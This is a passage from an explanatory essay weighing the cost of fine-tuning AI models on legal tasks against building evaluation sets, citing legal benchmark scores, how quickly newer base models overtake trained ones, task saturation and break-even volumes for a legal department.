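The advantage gained from a successful training run may not last long. GLM 4.7, after training, led the ranking on Mercor's corporate law tasks with 26.6%. About five months later, Kimi K3 came out and scored 58.8% without such training.

Kimi K3 clearly overtook the trained model, but the exact gap is uncertain because the two scores may come from different versions of the benchmark. Both give the share of corporate law tasks completed on the first attempt. Harvey, which quotes the 58.8% for Kimi K3, used the original judge for its own run, which suggests that the Kimi K3 score predates the September revision. If so, it may include credit for hedged answers, as the GLM 4.7 score may. If it comes from the revised version, Kimi K3 had clearer tasks. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, a copy of the developer's description of the model, gives a score of 41.0% for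 all three professions in July, far above the 24.0% that had led the overall ranking in January.

In a second case, Applied Compute trained GLM-5.1 on legal tasks, and its criterion pass rate on Harvey's benchmark rose from 85.3% to 91.3%. The next version, GLM-5.2, scored 91.0% without that training, though in a run with different software and a different judge. The ordinary update from GLM's developer apparently raised the score about as much as the legal training had.

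Harvey had faced the same problem before. Sacra's *Harvey at $75M ARR* (2025) reports that general models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Harvey's earlier fine-tuned legal model, and that Harvey then stopped presenting itself as a maker of specialised models. Harvey itself said in May 2025 that seven models had overtaken its original system in less than a year.

The objection doesn't hold everywhere. Tenet completed 19.7% of the held-out tasks on Harvey's benchmark, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Tenet's base model, completed 11.7% in a later test by Vals AI. Several rented models did score higher than Tenet by November. At Bridgewater, GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than the older GPT-5.2 and was only marginally more accurate. New base models seem to improve quickly at general skills, including the handling of files and tools that accounts for much of the gain in legal training,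 but they have no way to learn an investor's unpublished preferences.

A firm's break-even calculation should therefore count the savings only until a better model arrives. If that takes five months, as it did for GLM 4.7, the document company will already have recovered its money. The legal department would have to review about 16,700 contracts a month to recover its money in that time.

### Training the next model on the same tasks

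A firm doesn't have to buy its tasks again when it changes models. Mercor used its ready-made set on two Qwen models of very different sizes, and both improved by 10 to 12 points. The training company Trajectory reused tasks and a method from its work on earlier models for Nvidia's new Nemotron 3 Ultra. ZenML's *Rapid Post-Training of Open-Weight Models for Legal AI Applications* (2026) reports that the work took less than 24 hours and raised the share of legal tasks completed from 0% to 5.8%.

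If computing costs are the same as in earlier runs, training a new model on an existing set of 300 tasks would cost between $84,000 and $351,000. For the first run, the firm would also have had to buy the tasks, for $600,000. The second run is therefore much easier to justify, provided the tasks are still hard enough and the verifier works on the new model's answers.

Trajectory's result also shows why a firm should test before it trains. Kimi K3 completes 10.8% of the tasks on Harvey's benchmark without special training, nearly twice as many as the trained Nemotron. Unless the firm has a reason to prefer Nemotron, such as its running cost, it would do better to switch base models before deciding whether to train.

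### When the tasks become too easy

Tasks also become less useful as models improve. Harvey reports in *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) that general models' scores had risen from 60% to 90% on a legal benchmark it published in 2024, so it began adding harder research tasks and work from other countries. The best overall score on Mercor's benchmark rose faster, from 24.0% in January 2026 to 84.2% by late November, although the September revision accounts for some of the rise.

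A firm that keeps retraining its model must keep replacing the tasks the model has learned to pass. If a third of 300 tasks became too easy with each new base model, replacing them at $2,000 each would cost $200,000 each time, which could be more than the cost of the computing.

A set stays useful longer as a test, especially if the firm measures consistency. When Bennett and colleagues had each model attempt every task four times, the most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all four attempts for only 56.3% of tasks. Two models with similar average scores can differ in consistency, and a lawyer who relies on one every day will notice.

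Tasks that every model passes can still help a firm choose a cheaper model. If a model at a tenth of the price passes all the tasks based on the department's routine contracts, the department can move that work to it. The department can also rerun the same tasks after an update to check whether it has broken anything.

### What measurement is worth by itself

A firm can earn back the cost of an evaluation set without training a model. Suppose the legal department spends $60,000 writing 200 tasks from its own contracts and finds that one rented model is 6.5 points more accurate than the one it uses, the same improvement Bridgewater got from training. At 500 contracts a month and $150 per correction, switching saves $58,500 a year, so the department recovers its money in about a year without hiring engineers.

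Public rankings can't replace this test, because a model's performance depends on the software around it. When Harvey ran Mercor's legal tasks in its own software, Claude Fable 5 scored 7.7 points higher than in Mercor's published results, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.2 points lower. Chan and colleagues found that adding a text search tool lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 73% to 68% but raised the older GPT-4.1's from 64% to 67%. A firm that chooses a model from a public ranking, or adds a tool because it helped another model, could make its results worse.

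A firm can also use its set to check whether a cheaper fix than training would be enough. Bridgewater needed labelled documents to discover that better instructions raised its score by 25 points. Mercor needed its tasks to find the faulty tools that had lowered its untrained model's score by six points. Mercor says one pass of training through the whole set would have added about as much.

Measurement therefore costs little and repays that cost at modest volumes, as long as the firm acts on the results. Training is worth its cost only if the firm has high volume, expensive failures or a standard it can't put into words, and preferably more than one of these. The legal department with 500 contracts a month should build the set, use it to choose a model and improve the instructions, and record the tasks that still fail. If those failures persist through the next two or three base models, the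 department will have better evidence that training is worth the money, and it will already have many of the tasks needed for training.
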